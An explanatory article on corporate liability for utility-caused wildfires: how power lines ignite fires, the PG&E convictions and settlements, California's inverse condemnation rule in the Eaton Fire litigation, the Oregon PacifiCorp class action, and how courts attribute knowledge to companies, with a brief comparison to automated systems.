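# Corporate liability for the PG&amp;E wildfires and other infrastructure disasters, and what it implies for blaming automated systems

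## How do power lines start fires, and what can the law do about it?

Corporate liability is the body of law that determines when a company, as distinct from its employees, must pay for harm or be punished for it. Power-line fires have been a hard test of that law, most of all in California, where one worn metal part can start a fire that kills dozens of people and bankrupts a large company. The best-known defendant is Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E), which supplies power to about 16 million people in the north and centre of the state.

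PG&E's worst fire, the Camp Fire of November 2018, killed 85 people in and around the town of Paradise. In June 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and agreed to a fine of $3.5 million. Prosecutors charged no employees, according to KQED's *As PG&E Pleads Guilty to 84 Deaths in Camp Fire* (2020). The Los Angeles Times article *PG&E is hit with $1.9-billion penalty over California wildfires* (2020) put the civil claims from the 2017 and 2018 fires at about $30 billion, enough to push the company into bankruptcy.

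Other utilities face the same danger. The state fire agency, Cal Fire, attributed eight of the fires in its *Top 20 Most Destructive California Wildfires* (2025) to power lines or other electrical causes. Investigators have since traced a ninth, the Eaton Fire of January 2025, to a Southern California Edison tower. That fire killed 19 people near Los Angeles.

### How a line ignites vegetation

Most overhead lines are bare metal, insulated by the air around them. When a line comes too close to a tree, another wire, the ground or the steel of its tower, current jumps across as an arc, a discharge with a temperature of thousands of degrees. *Distribution feeder caused wildfires* (2012), by the Texas A&M University engineers Russell, Benner and Wischkaemper, lists four things that can set dry grass alight: the arc itself, the hot metal it throws off, embers from burning vegetation, and burning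 oil from transformers and similar equipment. Aluminium particles burn as well as melt, and a particle 1.5 millimetres across can still be alight when it lands well away from the line.

A broken power line can stay live after it falls. Fuses and circuit breakers cut the power when they detect the surge of current from a short circuit, but the ground can conduct too poorly to produce one. According to Texas A&M's *How Do Powerlines Cause Wildfires?*, too little current flows to trip these devices in as many as 30% of cases where a single live wire breaks and falls. The wire then arcs on the ground, sometimes for tens of minutes, until a customer calls to report an outage.

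Trees cause some of these breaks. The Zogg Fire of 2020 began when a gray pine fell across a 12,000-volt line. The state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), found in its *Incident Investigation Report* (2022) that PG&E had identified the pine for removal in 2018 but left it standing. A standing tree can also start a fire. In the Butte Fire of 2015, a pine grew into the wire, burst into flame and dropped embers on dry leaves. PG&E and two contractors had removed two neighbouring pines that January, and state investigators concluded that this removal led to the failure, according to Firehouse's *Cal Fire Seeks $90M from Power Co. for Butte Wildfire*.

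The process can also be slow. Russell and colleagues describe a broken branch that hung across two wires in November 2004. The branch charred until it could carry a large current, and an 800-amp arc flashed over. A recloser, an automatic switch, cut the power and restored it two seconds later in case the fault had cleared. It operated 17 times in all over the next 24 hours, and each arc damaged the wire a little more until it burned through and fell. None of the 140 customers on that stretch complained before the final outage. Any one of those arcs could have started a fire in drier weather.

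On the high-voltage lines that cross the mountains, a fire may start at the tower. The Camp Fire started when a hook that had hung for decades on a nearly century-old tower wore through and snapped, and the live cable swung against the steel. ABC10, a Sacramento television station, reported from state photographs that investigators found scorch marks where 115,000 volts had entered the tower and bits of molten metal on the ground below. In the Kincade Fire of 2019, a jumper failed, which is a short cable that connects sections of line at a tower. It arced as it broke and again when it touched the tower, according to the CPUC's *Incident Investigation Report* (2021). PG&E had turned off smaller lines nearby that day because of the fire weather, a precaution called a public safety power shutoff, but had left this one live.

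Electrical equipment can arc even when it is out of service. The Eaton Fire began at an out-of-service tower, according to Firehouse's *Arc from Tower Sparked Deadly '25 Eaton Fire, Probe Shows* (2026). Video showed two arcs in quick succession and burning material dropping into the brush, which caught fire within 12 seconds.

### A private company with public prices

PG&E is an investor-owned utility, a private company that belongs to shareholders, holds a monopoly in its territory, and may charge only the prices that the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approves. The monopoly is usually justified on the grounds that a second set of poles and wires would be wasteful and unsafe. The California Senate's briefing paper *The California Public Utilities Commission and the Public Advocates Office Annual Update* (2026) describes an exchange in which the company gets an exclusive licence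 and the CPUC gets control of its rates. Investor-owned utilities serve about 75% of Californians, and most of the rest buy power from utilities that cities or other local bodies own.

How the company earns money can affect how it maintains its lines. Day-to-day costs, including inspections and tree trimming, are passed on to customers without a profit margin, while money invested in new infrastructure can earn shareholders a return, up to a cap set by the commission. The utility forecasts its costs for four years and may profit from the difference if it spends less. The CPUC's *Understanding Electric Rates* describes this as an incentive to run the business efficiently. It is, but for the first few years skipping maintenance can save as much as doing it more cheaply. To counter this, the commission can refuse to let the utility charge customers for costs it finds imprudent, which leaves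 shareholders to pay them.

### PG&E's disasters since 2010

- September 2010, San Bruno. A gas pipeline exploded and killed eight people. A federal jury convicted PG&E of six felonies in 2016, and the judge imposed a $3 million fine and five years' probation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, in *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program* (2017).
- September 2015, Butte Fire. Two people died. The CPUC issued citations totalling $8.3 million.
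- October 2017, North Bay fires. The wine-country fires killed 46 people by the count in Gorman's *Prosecutors Decline to File Criminal Charges against PG&E for Wine Country Fires* (2019); other counts give 44. Of these, 22 died in the Tubbs Fire, which Cal Fire found that PG&E's equipment did not cause. Prosecutors in four counties declined to charge the company over the fires there that its lines had started.
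- November 2018, Camp Fire. It killed 85 people. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire.
- October 2019, Kincade Fire. Nobody died. Sonoma County filed 33 criminal charges and dropped them in a 2022 settlement.
- September 2020, Zogg Fire. Four people died. A judge dismissed the manslaughter charges in exchange for a $50 million settlement, as Courthouse News (2023) reported.
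- July 2021, Dixie Fire. Cal Fire lists one death, although prosecutors said there were none. Five counties settled a civil case for nearly $30 million and filed no criminal charges.

### Four ways the law can respond

Two of those seven disasters ended in a conviction. The rest ended in settlements, citations or a decision not to prosecute, partly because plaintiffs, prosecutors and regulators have to prove different things. A fire can lead to a civil suit for damages, separate criminal cases against the company and individuals in it, and regulatory action, and several of these may run at once.

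In a civil suit, people who lost homes or relatives ask for money. They usually have to show negligence, a failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. For example, a shopkeeper who knows about a puddle by the door and leaves it there all afternoon is negligent towards a customer who slips on it. The people suing need to show only that negligence is more likely than not. An award against a negligent utility can cover environmental damage, the cost of replanting forest, and lost profits, according to Legal Planet's *Wildfire Liability in California*, a primer on an environmental-law blog.

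Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm it caused even if it wasn't careless. In California, for example, the owner of a dog that bites a visitor must pay even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. The state's courts hold utilities to a similar no-fault standard for property damage, under a constitutional doctrine called inverse condemnation. In both cases, the defendant owes compensation but is not convicted of a crime.

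A criminal case is harder to prove. Most crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as knowledge or recklessness. Someone who takes another person's umbrella by mistake, for example, has not stolen it. For deaths in a fire, California prosecutors generally rely on criminal negligence, conduct so far below ordinary care that it amounts to disregard for human life, and they must convince every juror beyond a reasonable doubt. In the 2017 cases, prosecutors did not press charges because they judged the evidence too weak to show that PG&E's failure to remove dead and dying trees was "reckless and incompatible with a proper regard for human life", according to KQED's *Counties Won't Press Charges Against PG&E for Series of October 2017 Fires* (2019). The fires had also destroyed much of the physical evidence.

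A company has no mind of its own, so the law attributes its employees' state of mind to it. It does this mainly through respondeat superior, the rule that an employer is liable for what its employees do within their jobs. A pizzeria is liable if its driver hits a cyclist on the way to a customer, but not if the driver does so on a day off. The rule developed in civil cases, and American federal courts also apply it to crimes.

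A convicted company faces modest penalties because it cannot go to prison and statutes cap its fines at sums that are small for a business of PG&E's size. Federal prosecutors first sought $562 million over San Bruno, but the legal maximum fell to $3 million after the allegations that would have allowed a larger fine were dismissed, KQED (2017) reported. The court also ordered an outside monitor, 10,000 hours of community service, and advertisements publicising PG&E's crimes. *PG&E Reaches $55 Million Deal to Avoid Criminal Charges* (Rodriguez and Liedtke, 2022) reports that the fine would have been $9.4 million for the Kincade Fire, most of it payable to the state, and about $330,000 for Dixie.

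Jill Ravitch, the Sonoma County district attorney, cited those limits as a reason for settling the Kincade case. The settlement brought her county $20.25 million and put PG&E under an independent monitor for five years, without an admission of wrongdoing. Ravitch was defending her own deal, but the figures support her reasoning. Since prosecutors can have this reason to settle, a dropped charge is poor evidence that the company was innocent.

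Under the California Penal Code, an individual convicted of involuntary manslaughter can be sentenced to two, three or four years in prison. But the prosecution must prove that the person's own criminal negligence caused the deaths. Respondeat superior does not help prosecutors here, because it makes employers liable for what their employees do, but does not make managers liable for their subordinates. After the Camp Fire, prosecutors discussed charging individuals at PG&E and decided that they lacked the evidence.

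The regulator, the CPUC, has the least to prove. It must find that the utility broke a safety rule, but it need not show a guilty mind or even that the breach caused the fire. Its Zogg investigation found four violations, including PG&E's failure to deal with the pine, its loss of a paper map, and its failure to inspect a wooden pole by 2007.

The sums can still be much larger than a criminal fine. In May 2020 the commission imposed a penalty of $1.937 billion for the Camp Fire and the 2017 fires, which CBS News (2020) called a record. Little of this was an ordinary fine. According to RCRC (2020), an association of California's rural counties, the commission barred PG&E from charging customers for nearly $1.8 billion of inspections, repairs and other wildfire costs, and made shareholders pay another $114 million for safety work. A regulator can punish a monopoly this way because it already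 controls the monopoly's prices.

### Why compare power lines with automated systems?

An automated system is a machine or program that acts without a person approving each action, from a switch on the grid to an AI agent. Accidents with these systems can be compared to wildfires because in both, the harm comes from a complex system that many people run, long after the decisions that caused it. In the case of the Kincade Fire, PG&E installed the jumper in 1973. The power plant it served shut down in 2001, and in 2006 PG&E disconnected the plant but left the last stretch of line live. In February 2019 an inspector climbed the tower and recorded no problem with the jumper, and in May a drone team used the wrong form and entered "N/A" for its condition. The jumper broke in October. The designer of an automated system, the firm that installs it and the operator on duty can be connected to an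 accident in much the same way, and the last step may involve no human decision. The grid already has such machines. In 2004, the recloser repeatedly sent current through that charred branch without anyone choosing to turn the power back on.

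## When must a utility pay for a fire?

Whether a utility must pay for a fire depends mainly on the state. In California, people whose property burns can recover their losses from the utility if its equipment caused the fire, without showing that it did anything wrong. In other western states, they generally have to prove negligence. The claims against Southern California Edison over the Eaton Fire show how California's rule works, and an Oregon class action against the utility PacifiCorp shows how the negligence rule works. Neither of these large cases had reached a final result by early December 2026.

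### Payment without fault in California

Inverse condemnation began as a limit on government. When a state wants land for a road, it can force the owner to sell through a proceeding called condemnation, but it has to pay a fair price. Sometimes a government takes or harms property without starting such a proceeding, such as when a new road embankment diverts a stream into a farmer's field. The farmer can then sue for the money the government should have paid. Lawyers call this suit inverse condemnation because the owner brings the case instead of the government.

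The federal Constitution requires compensation only when a government takes property. California's constitution also requires it when a government damages property for a public use, and many other states have similar clauses. California is unusual because its courts apply the clause to private power companies. According to Legal Planet, other states either reject such claims against private utilities or have not clearly decided the matter.

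The main precedent is *Barham v. Southern California Edison*, a 1999 wildfire decision. The court treated Edison like a public body for two reasons. A utility serves the public and can take private land for its lines to do so. It can also raise its rates to cover what it pays out, much as a government can raise taxes. The rule is meant, in the court's words, to "spread among the benefiting community" a burden that would otherwise fall on a few people. If a fire does $1 billion of damage to 2,000 homes, the loss averages $500,000 per household, but it comes to $200 each when divided among five million electricity customers.

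To win, a property owner has to establish three things:

- The equipment was a public improvement, meaning something built for public use.
- It was a substantial cause of the damage.
- The damage was to property.

In *City of Oroville v. Superior Court* (2019), California's Supreme Court required a closer link between a public improvement and the damage. Sewage had backed up from a city sewer into a dental office, where the dentists had not installed a legally required valve that would have kept it out. The court ruled for the city, holding that owners must show that the damage came from a risk inherent in how the public body designed, built or maintained the improvement. A bare live wire that sparks in a gale easily meets this test. A line that has carried no power for decades is a harder case, and the Eaton litigation depends partly on whether such a line meets the test.

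The rule covers only property. A family that lost both its house and a grandmother can claim for the house without proving fault, but has to prove negligence to recover for her death.

### Can the utility pass the cost on?

Utilities object to the comparison with taxes because a city can raise taxes on its own, whereas a private utility needs the CPUC's permission to raise rates. If the commission refuses, shareholders bear a loss that the rule was supposed to spread across the community.

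Edison's experience after the Woolsey Fire of 2018 partly supports this objection, because customers paid part of the cost. CPUC (2025) approved a settlement that let the company recover about $1.9 billion from them, or 35% of the costs in its main account for wildfire expenses. Those figures imply a total of about $5.4 billion, so Edison had to absorb about $3.5 billion.

Fault therefore still matters in California, but at a later stage. A court first decides whether the utility owes the victims money. The commission then considers whether the utility acted prudently and decides how much of the bill customers should pay. Victims don't have to wait for the commission to judge decades of maintenance, but the utility has to pay them first and ask to recover the money from customers afterwards. Edison applied to recover its Woolsey costs in October 2024 and got its answer in December 2025, seven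 years after the fire. A utility with large enough claims can go bankrupt in the meantime, as PG&E did.

Legal Planet describes two further criticisms. The prospect of compensation may weaken people's incentive to avoid living in places that burn, and broad liability makes it harder for utilities to buy insurance or raise money cheaply. The effect on where people live is probably small, since few people buy a house expecting to sue a power company years later. The effect on utilities' finances is easier to see. Greg Abel, chief executive of PacifiCorp's owner, Berkshire Hathaway, makes a similar argument about Oregon, which has no such rule. He has said that large wildfire payouts endanger the bargain between utilities and their regulators.

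The rule comes from the state constitution, so California's legislature could not simply repeal it. Instead, the legislature created a wildfire fund, a pool of utility and customer money that pays claims above a threshold. Debate over further reform continues. Edison's chief executive, Pedro Pizarro, warned in October 2026 that delay into 2027 would be costly (DiGangi, 2026, *Lack of wildfire reform is having 'dire and escalating impacts'*).

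### The Eaton Fire and the idle tower

The Eaton Fire of January 2025 is a difficult test of the California rule because the line on the tower where it started had been out of service since 1971. The fire destroyed more than 9,400 buildings, many of them in the suburb of Altadena. By August 2026, more than 32,000 plaintiffs had sued Edison, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Equipment Blamed for Deadly Eaton Fire in Los Angeles* (2026). Insurers are also suing. An insurer that pays a homeowner's claim can usually take over the homeowner's right to recover that money from whoever caused the loss (subrogation).

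A disconnected line can still carry current for a moment. Current in a wire creates a magnetic field, and a sudden change in that field can drive a current through another wire nearby. Lawyers for the victims allege that a power surge on an active line near the tower re-energised the idle line in this way, and that sparks from it lit the brush below.

The insurers have evidence that fits this account. Edison's equipment recorded two electrical faults on the night of the fire, and the insurers match these to the two arcs on the video, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Rejects Blame for LA Fire Tied to Tower Idle Since 1971* (2026). Pizarro told investors in late July 2026 that "no other viable alternatives have appeared" to explain the fire. He also thinks nobody may ever know exactly how it started, according to Stone's *Edison CEO says we may never know exactly how Eaton Fire sparked*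 (2026). Both statements can be true, because investigators can identify what produced a spark without settling how current reached it.

Edison has contested the claims, arguing that the line was not a public improvement because it had long been disconnected from the grid and served no customers when the fire began. It also disputes the sequence of events that re-energised the line, and argues that overgrown brush and failures in the water system may have added to the damage.

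The insurers asked Judge Laura Seigle of the Los Angeles Superior Court to hold Edison liable for property losses without a trial. A judge can do this only if the evidence leaves no real dispute for a jury to resolve. On August 11, 2026, Seigle tentatively refused. She wrote that the evidence did not establish "as a matter of law" that wildfire was an inherent risk of Edison's idle lines. The insurers' lawyer, Adam Romney, argued that Edison could have foreseen that the line might become live again. Seigle answered that inherent risk and substantial causation were separate requirements and that "both must be present", according to Carrier Management (2026).

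This was a setback for the insurers, but it did not clear Edison. In October the company asked for the opposite ruling, that the owners had no inverse condemnation claim, and Seigle refused that too. She wrote that Edison had cited no legal authority for the idea that a line built to serve the public stops being a public improvement when it is idle. Claims Journal's *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire* (2026) reported that an initial trial on inverse condemnation would begin in late January 2027.

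Edison's argument about public use also looks weak for a practical reason. If disconnecting a line ended no-fault liability, a utility could avoid that liability while leaving the line standing, even though removing it would be safer. Edison's argument about inherent risk is better. People do not normally expect a disconnected line to start a fire, and the victims will have to show that this danger came from the way Edison designed or maintained the line. They can reply that engineers have long known that a live line can induce current in a disconnected one beside it, and that Edison chose to leave them side by side.

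Holly Froum, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, considers a settlement before or during the trial likely. Froum thought the August ruling gave Edison some leverage, but a jury could still find the idle equipment inherently risky. Edison had already settled with one insurance claimant in September 2025. It agreed to pay 52 cents for each dollar the claimant paid its policyholders, up to a cap, and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Southern California Edison Enters Eaton Fire Settlement Pact* (2025). The claimant had paid out about $500 million by then, so Edison's share would be about $260 million. Edison also offers direct payments to victims who agree not to sue.

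Even if the owners won completely in January, the families of the 19 dead would still have to prove negligence, and the CPUC would still have to decide whether Edison had acted prudently, which determines how much shareholders lose. No court has ruled on whether the company's conduct was worse than negligent. The October 2026 headlines about "willful misconduct" reported an allegation by Muddy Waters, an investment firm that had bet on Edison's share price falling. *Edison Drops on Willful Misconduct Allegations in Eaton Fire Case* (Menon, 2026) reports that the shares fell more than 3% after the allegation. Because Muddy Waters had a financial interest in that drop, its allegation needs independent support.

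### Can a utility share the blame?

Edison has also tried to make public agencies pay part of the damages. Seigle allowed it to pursue Los Angeles County over the brush that fed the fire, but she blocked its claim that officials had warned residents too late, because California law gives first responders broad immunity. Insurance Journal's *Edison Gets Mixed Rulings on Bid to Spread Blame for LA Wildfire* (2026) reported that, according to Edison's complaint, 18 of the 19 deaths occurred in one part of Altadena, where the first evacuation notices arrived more than nine hours after the fire began. Even if late warnings led to deaths, the county would not have to pay Edison a share of the damages for them. Seigle also dismissed claims against three water districts because Edison had described their alleged failures too vaguely.

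Victims of the Palisades Fire, which burned another part of Los Angeles in the same month, have had more success with a claim about the water supply. They allege that the city's water and power department had drained a reservoir for repairs, which left fire hydrants with too little pressure. In February 2026 Judge Samantha Jessner allowed property owners to pursue this claim against the department, according to Insurance Journal (2026). She did not decide whether the empty reservoir had caused any damage. The ruling suggests that a public utility in California may have to pay for a fire that its equipment did not start.

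### PacifiCorp and the Labor Day fires

Fire victims in Oregon have had to prove that the utility was at fault. PacifiCorp owns Pacific Power, the state's second-largest electric utility. Over the Labor Day weekend of 2020, forecasters warned of hurricane-force winds and fire officials of extreme danger. PacifiCorp's managers left the power on, and live wires came down in wooded areas. Fires across the state that weekend killed 11 people and destroyed more than 3,000 buildings.

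Residents sued PacifiCorp over four of the fires in *James v. PacifiCorp*: the Santiam Canyon Fire, the Echo Mountain Complex near Lincoln City, the South Obenchain Fire near Eagle Point and the 242 Fire near Chiloquin. Together, these fires damaged more than 2,000 properties. The residents brought the case as a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Lawyers on both sides called it the first class action against a power utility over wildfire damage, according to OPB's *Wildfire survivors pack courtroom for PacifiCorp lawsuit* (2026).

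The trial court split the case into two stages. The first, in 2023, dealt with fault, and the jury found PacifiCorp grossly negligent for all four fires. Gross negligence is a far more serious lack of care than ordinary negligence. It is often a condition for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. The finding applied to 17 named plaintiffs and a class of thousands of other people.

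From January 2024, new juries in a series of short trials decided how much individual victims should receive. The awards averaged about $5 million each, including money for emotional distress. Then, in February 2026, a jury awarded $305 million to 16 survivors of the Santiam Canyon Fire, or about $19 million each. Claims Journal's *Berkshire-Owned Utility's Wildfire Lawsuits Head to Oregon Supreme Court* (2026) reported that 201 plaintiffs had won $1.25 billion in all. Standard & Poor's warned that further awards on this scale could reduce PacifiCorp's credit rating to "junk".

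By late March 2026, PacifiCorp had agreed to pay about $2.2 billion to settle with some 4,600 other claimants, according to Insurance Journal. That is about $480,000 each, roughly a tenth of the early jury average, though the claims may have differed in size. The gap helps explain why PacifiCorp fought so hard over the class action and why the plaintiffs wanted to keep it.

### One sentence in the jury instructions

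On April 8, 2026, the Oregon Court of Appeals threw out the 2023 verdict and the awards based on it. The trial judge, Steffan Alexander, had told jurors they "may assume that the evidence at trial applies to all class members". Judge Anna Joyce wrote for the appeals court that this was an error, because much of the evidence concerned particular fires. The fires were more than 100 miles apart. A broken wire near Chiloquin, for example, is no evidence of what burned a house near the coast.

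The problem was worst in the Santiam Canyon, which had several ignition points. Joyce wrote that the plaintiffs had no "single, unified theory of causation" for that fire (Ehrlich, 2026, *PacifiCorp wins victory in Oregon wildfire lawsuit*). The court sent the case back to Alexander and suggested that he reconsider whether the victims belonged in one class. The plaintiffs' lawyers correctly pointed out that the court had not cleared PacifiCorp of negligence or of starting the fires, but without a valid verdict their clients could not collect the awards.

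The lawyers also objected to Joyce's part in the decision because she had represented PacifiCorp in private practice and had not disclosed it. Joyce replied that the two cases were unrelated to the fires, although one had briefly overlapped with the wildfire litigation, and that she had no financial interest in the outcome. She referred the request to disqualify her to the Court of Appeals (Ehrlich, 2026, *Dispute over $2.2 billion to thousands of wildfire survivors*).

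The Oregon Supreme Court took the case in June 2026 and heard arguments on November 3. PacifiCorp's lawyer, Theodore Boutrous, said that the instruction had invited jurors to assume that all the evidence applied to everyone "when it clearly didn't". The victims' lawyer, Nicholas Rosinia, replied that the instruction had not told jurors to treat proof about one fire as proof about all four. OPB reported that many of the justices seemed to doubt that the instruction had confused anyone. They noted that the jury had answered separate questions and filled out a separate verdict form for each fire.

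The separate forms are a good answer to the worry that jurors mixed up the four fires, but they help less with the Santiam Canyon, where one form covered a fire with several possible sources. The plaintiffs also stressed that PacifiCorp's failures to insulate lines, trim trees and prepare a plan to shut off the power were common to all the fires. That evidence helps much more in deciding whether the company was careless than in deciding which houses burned as a result.

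On November 20 the Oregon Supreme Court widened its review to every error PacifiCorp had alleged on appeal, including whether Alexander should have allowed a class action at all, according to Claims Journal's *Berkshire-Owned Utility Lauds Oregon High Court's Expanded Review of Wildfire Suit* (2026). The court will consider whether each victim had to prove individually that PacifiCorp's negligence caused their loss and, if so, whether the 2023 verdict or the later trials settled the point. Focal News' *Oregon Supreme Court Widens Review of PacifiCorp Wildfire Class Action* (2026) reports that further written arguments are due by January 11, 2027, and that the next hearing is on April 6.

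Both sides welcomed the wider review. The victims could regain their $1.25 billion and the right to pursue more than 1,000 further claims. If PacifiCorp wins, the whole case could return to the start. PacifiCorp also argues that Oregon law does not allow damages for pain and suffering in this case. If the justices agree, the awards could shrink even if the finding of gross negligence stands. The damages trials remain on hold in the meantime. Berkshire has estimated that its total wildfire liability could reach tens of billions of dollars.

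### Why each victim's loss is hard to trace

A victim who has to prove negligence must show that the utility failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused a line to ignite something, and that the resulting fire reached the victim's property and did damage that would not otherwise have happened. Thousands of victims can share the evidence for the first step, but the evidence for the later steps can differ from one street to the next.

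PacifiCorp blames the destruction in the Santiam Canyon on embers from the Beachie Creek Fire, a lightning-caused fire that was burning nearby. The Oregon Department of Forestry reported in 2025 that it had found no evidence connecting the company's equipment to the Santiam Canyon Fire (Ehrlich, 2026, *PacifiCorp now owes over $1B in Oregon wildfires class-action lawsuit*). The victims' lawyers accuse the department of ignoring key witnesses, including federal firefighters who were the first to respond. The 2023 jury reached its verdict before the report came out, but if the case is retried, a jury may hear both the report and the criticism of it.

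The plaintiffs also had an argument that did not require them to prove which fire burned each house. They presented evidence that power lines had started several fires in the canyon and that these fires had forced firefighters to leave. On this theory, PacifiCorp's negligence could have contributed to the loss of a house ignited by embers from the lightning fire, because nobody was there to save it. But whether the firefighters' absence mattered also varies from house to house. Had they stayed, they might have saved a building at the edge of a town but still lost one deep in the forest.

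Courts have dealt with merging fires for more than a century. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a locomotive may have joined with other fires before it reached the plaintiff's land. The railway could argue that the land would have burned anyway. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in causing the damage. Under this kind of rule, a defendant can't escape liability merely because another fire would have done the same harm, but the victim still has to show that the defendant's fire reached the property.

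How a court groups the victims of a fire can change who gets paid. Suppose a fire destroys 600 houses in one town and 400 in another. The evidence supports a 90% chance that power lines were responsible in the first town, but only a 15% chance in the second. If a jury applies the civil standard of "more likely than not" to each town separately, the owners in the first town win and those in the second lose. But the average chance across all 1,000 houses is 60%, so a jury that treats them as one group could make the utility pay for every house, including the 400 it probably did not burn.

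Grouping can also hurt victims. If the second town were much larger, the average would fall below 50%, and owners with strong evidence could lose along with everyone else. A court can avoid both errors by making each owner prove causation separately, but this is expensive because it may require experts on wind, embers and electrical faults for every property. A family with a modest loss may not find a lawyer willing to take the case. Alexander's court had scheduled another 167 trials through 2027 just to decide how much each victim should get. A sensible compromise would divide the class by fire, and the Santiam Canyon by area, so that people with similar evidence share a trial.

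California's rule does not require owners to prove fault, but they must still prove causation. This is easier for the Eaton fire than for the fires in the Santiam Canyon because investigators traced Eaton to one tower and have video of the arcs. If Edison's equipment had been one of several possible sources, owners in Altadena would face some of the same difficulties as those in Oregon.

### Settlements in Hawaii, Colorado and Texas

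Other utilities have settled before a jury could decide whether they were at fault. The largest settlement followed the fire that destroyed the Hawaiian town of Lahaina in August 2023 and killed 102 people. Broken power lines started a fire in the morning. Firefighters believed they had put it out, but it rekindled in the afternoon and spread through the town. Hawaiian Electric accepted that its lines had caused the morning fire but blamed the fire department for leaving too early. In 2024 the company agreed to pay about $2 billion of a settlement worth about $4 billion, without admitting liability. The state, Maui County, landowners and telecommunications companies agreed to pay the rest. A settlement like this can divide the cost among several contributors without a ruling on how much of the harm each caused.

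Xcel Energy faced a similar dispute over the Marshall Fire, which killed two people and destroyed more than 1,000 homes near Boulder, Colorado, in December 2021. Investigators concluded that it began as two fires, one from the remains of an earlier fire on private land and the other most probably from an Xcel power line that had come loose. Xcel denied that its line had started the second fire. In September 2025, just before trial, it agreed to pay about $640 million without admitting fault. The company expected its insurance to cover more than half. Two telecommunications companies were also part of the settlement.

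Xcel acknowledged that its equipment appeared to have started the Smokehouse Creek Fire, which burned more than a million acres in the Texas Panhandle in 2024, but denied that it had been negligent. It then invited claims and has settled many of them individually, for hundreds of millions of dollars in total. Landowners also sued the contractor that had inspected Xcel's poles. Under Texas law, an owner who refused Xcel's offer still had to prove that the company had been negligent, whereas in California its acknowledgement would have proved most of a claim for a burned house.

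## How was PG&E convicted of crimes?

PG&E was convicted in two cases over its disasters since 2010, at the San Bruno trial in 2016 and by pleading guilty over the Camp Fire in 2020. No employee was a defendant in either case, so prosecutors had to attribute a guilty state of mind to the company itself.

### The San Bruno trial

The gas pipe that exploded in San Bruno in September 2010 burst at a seam with an incomplete weld, but PG&E had described that section as seamless. The technology news site GovTech reported that jurors at the trial saw a March 2009 email in which an engineer told managers there were "a ton of errors" in the records for three local pipelines, including this one.

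The 2014 indictment charged PG&E with 28 counts, 27 of them under the Natural Gas Pipeline Safety Act, which makes it a crime to break federal pipeline standards knowingly and willfully. Prosecutors did not charge the company with killing the eight people who died in the explosion, and under the Act they did not have to prove that a particular violation had caused it. Judge Thelton Henderson dismissed some of the pipeline counts as duplicates, and the jury eventually decided 11 of them and one count of obstructing a federal investigation.

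The pipeline counts concerned record-keeping and safety checks. For example, an operator may have to treat an old pipe as high-risk after its pressure has gone too high, because the extra pressure can make a hidden flaw unstable. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding And Multiple Violations* (2016), the evidence showed that PG&E had willfully failed to do this properly, and that it knew its records were inaccurate or incomplete and did not fix them. PG&E replied that the rules were unclear and left room for its engineers' judgment, Courthouse News reported.

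The obstruction count concerned a letter in which PG&E withdrew a document it had given the National Transportation Safety Board during the federal investigation of the explosion. The document was a copy of a policy under which PG&E did not treat many of its oldest urban pipelines as high-risk. PG&E said it was an unapproved draft sent in error, but the company had in fact followed the policy from 2009 until April 2011.

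On August 9, 2016, after a trial of five and a half weeks, the jury convicted PG&E of obstruction and five of the pipeline counts, and acquitted it of the other six. *PG&E Can't Escape Conviction In Pipeline Explosion* (Salvatore, 2016) reported that Henderson refused to overturn the convictions in November. The law capped the fine at $500,000 per count, or $3 million in all. Prosecutors had first sought a far larger fine but dropped that effort four days into the jury's deliberations. Design World reported that they did not explain why.

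### How can a company act willfully?

In the 18th century, English law held that a corporation could not commit a crime, although its members could. In *New York Central* (1909), a case about a railroad that had paid illegal rebates, the U.S. Supreme Court saw "no good reason" why a corporation should not be charged with the knowledge and purposes of its agents (Crudo and Schalkwyk, 2017, *Prosecuting the Corporate Mind*). This applied the doctrine of respondeat superior to crime. Prosecutors must prove that at least one employee committed every element of the offence, including the guilty state of mind, and acted at least partly to benefit the company.

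This rule works badly when different employees know different things. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) gives an example in which one employee certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Another employee knows about a conflict but not about the certificate. The company has made a false statement, but neither employee has lied.

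Collective knowledge is the theory that a company knows the sum of what its employees know, even if no single employee knows all of it. The best-known case is *Bank of New England* (1987), in which a bank failed to file legally required reports on currency transactions. The trial judge told jurors that if employees A, B and C each knew one part of the reporting requirement, "the bank knows them all", and the appeals court approved the instruction. By the same reasoning, the company in the example knows both that it filed the certificate and that the certificate was false.

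This does not mean the company lied, because a lie requires an intent to deceive and neither employee had one. Courts have therefore been much more willing to combine employees' knowledge than to combine their intent. Even in *Bank of New England*, prosecutors could point to a culpable head teller, who had received a memo about the reports and knew that one was due but chose not to file it because the person involved was "a good customer". However, the court also said that the bank's own "flagrant indifference" to its duties could be enough, which gave prosecutors an argument for cases where they could not identify a culpable employee.

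### What the judge told the PG&E jury

Prosecutors in the San Bruno case made a similar argument before the trial. They told the grand jury that it could charge PG&E based on "the actions of all of its employees". PG&E asked Henderson to dismiss the indictment because of this, and he refused in December 2015. He reasoned that PG&E had a legal duty to follow the safety rules, and that if its employees' knowledge showed it had failed to do so, the company could be said to have willfully disregarded that duty. He followed a 1974 decision against a trucking company whose employees collectively knew that it was violating driver-safety rules.

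Commentators disagree about whether the trial jury heard the same theory. Solow, a former head of the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, wrote in *What Does A Corporation Have to "Know" To Be Criminally Prosecuted?* (2016) that it did. He reported that the court let jurors rely on the "collective knowledge of its employees" and infer willfulness from the company's legal duty. Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts* (2016) also reported that the government won without proving that any particular employee had a guilty mind. But Nyquist and colleagues cite Instruction 28, "Willful Intent of a Corporation", from a court order of July 26, 2016, which they say allowed jurors to find that PG&E acted willfully only if a particular employee did.

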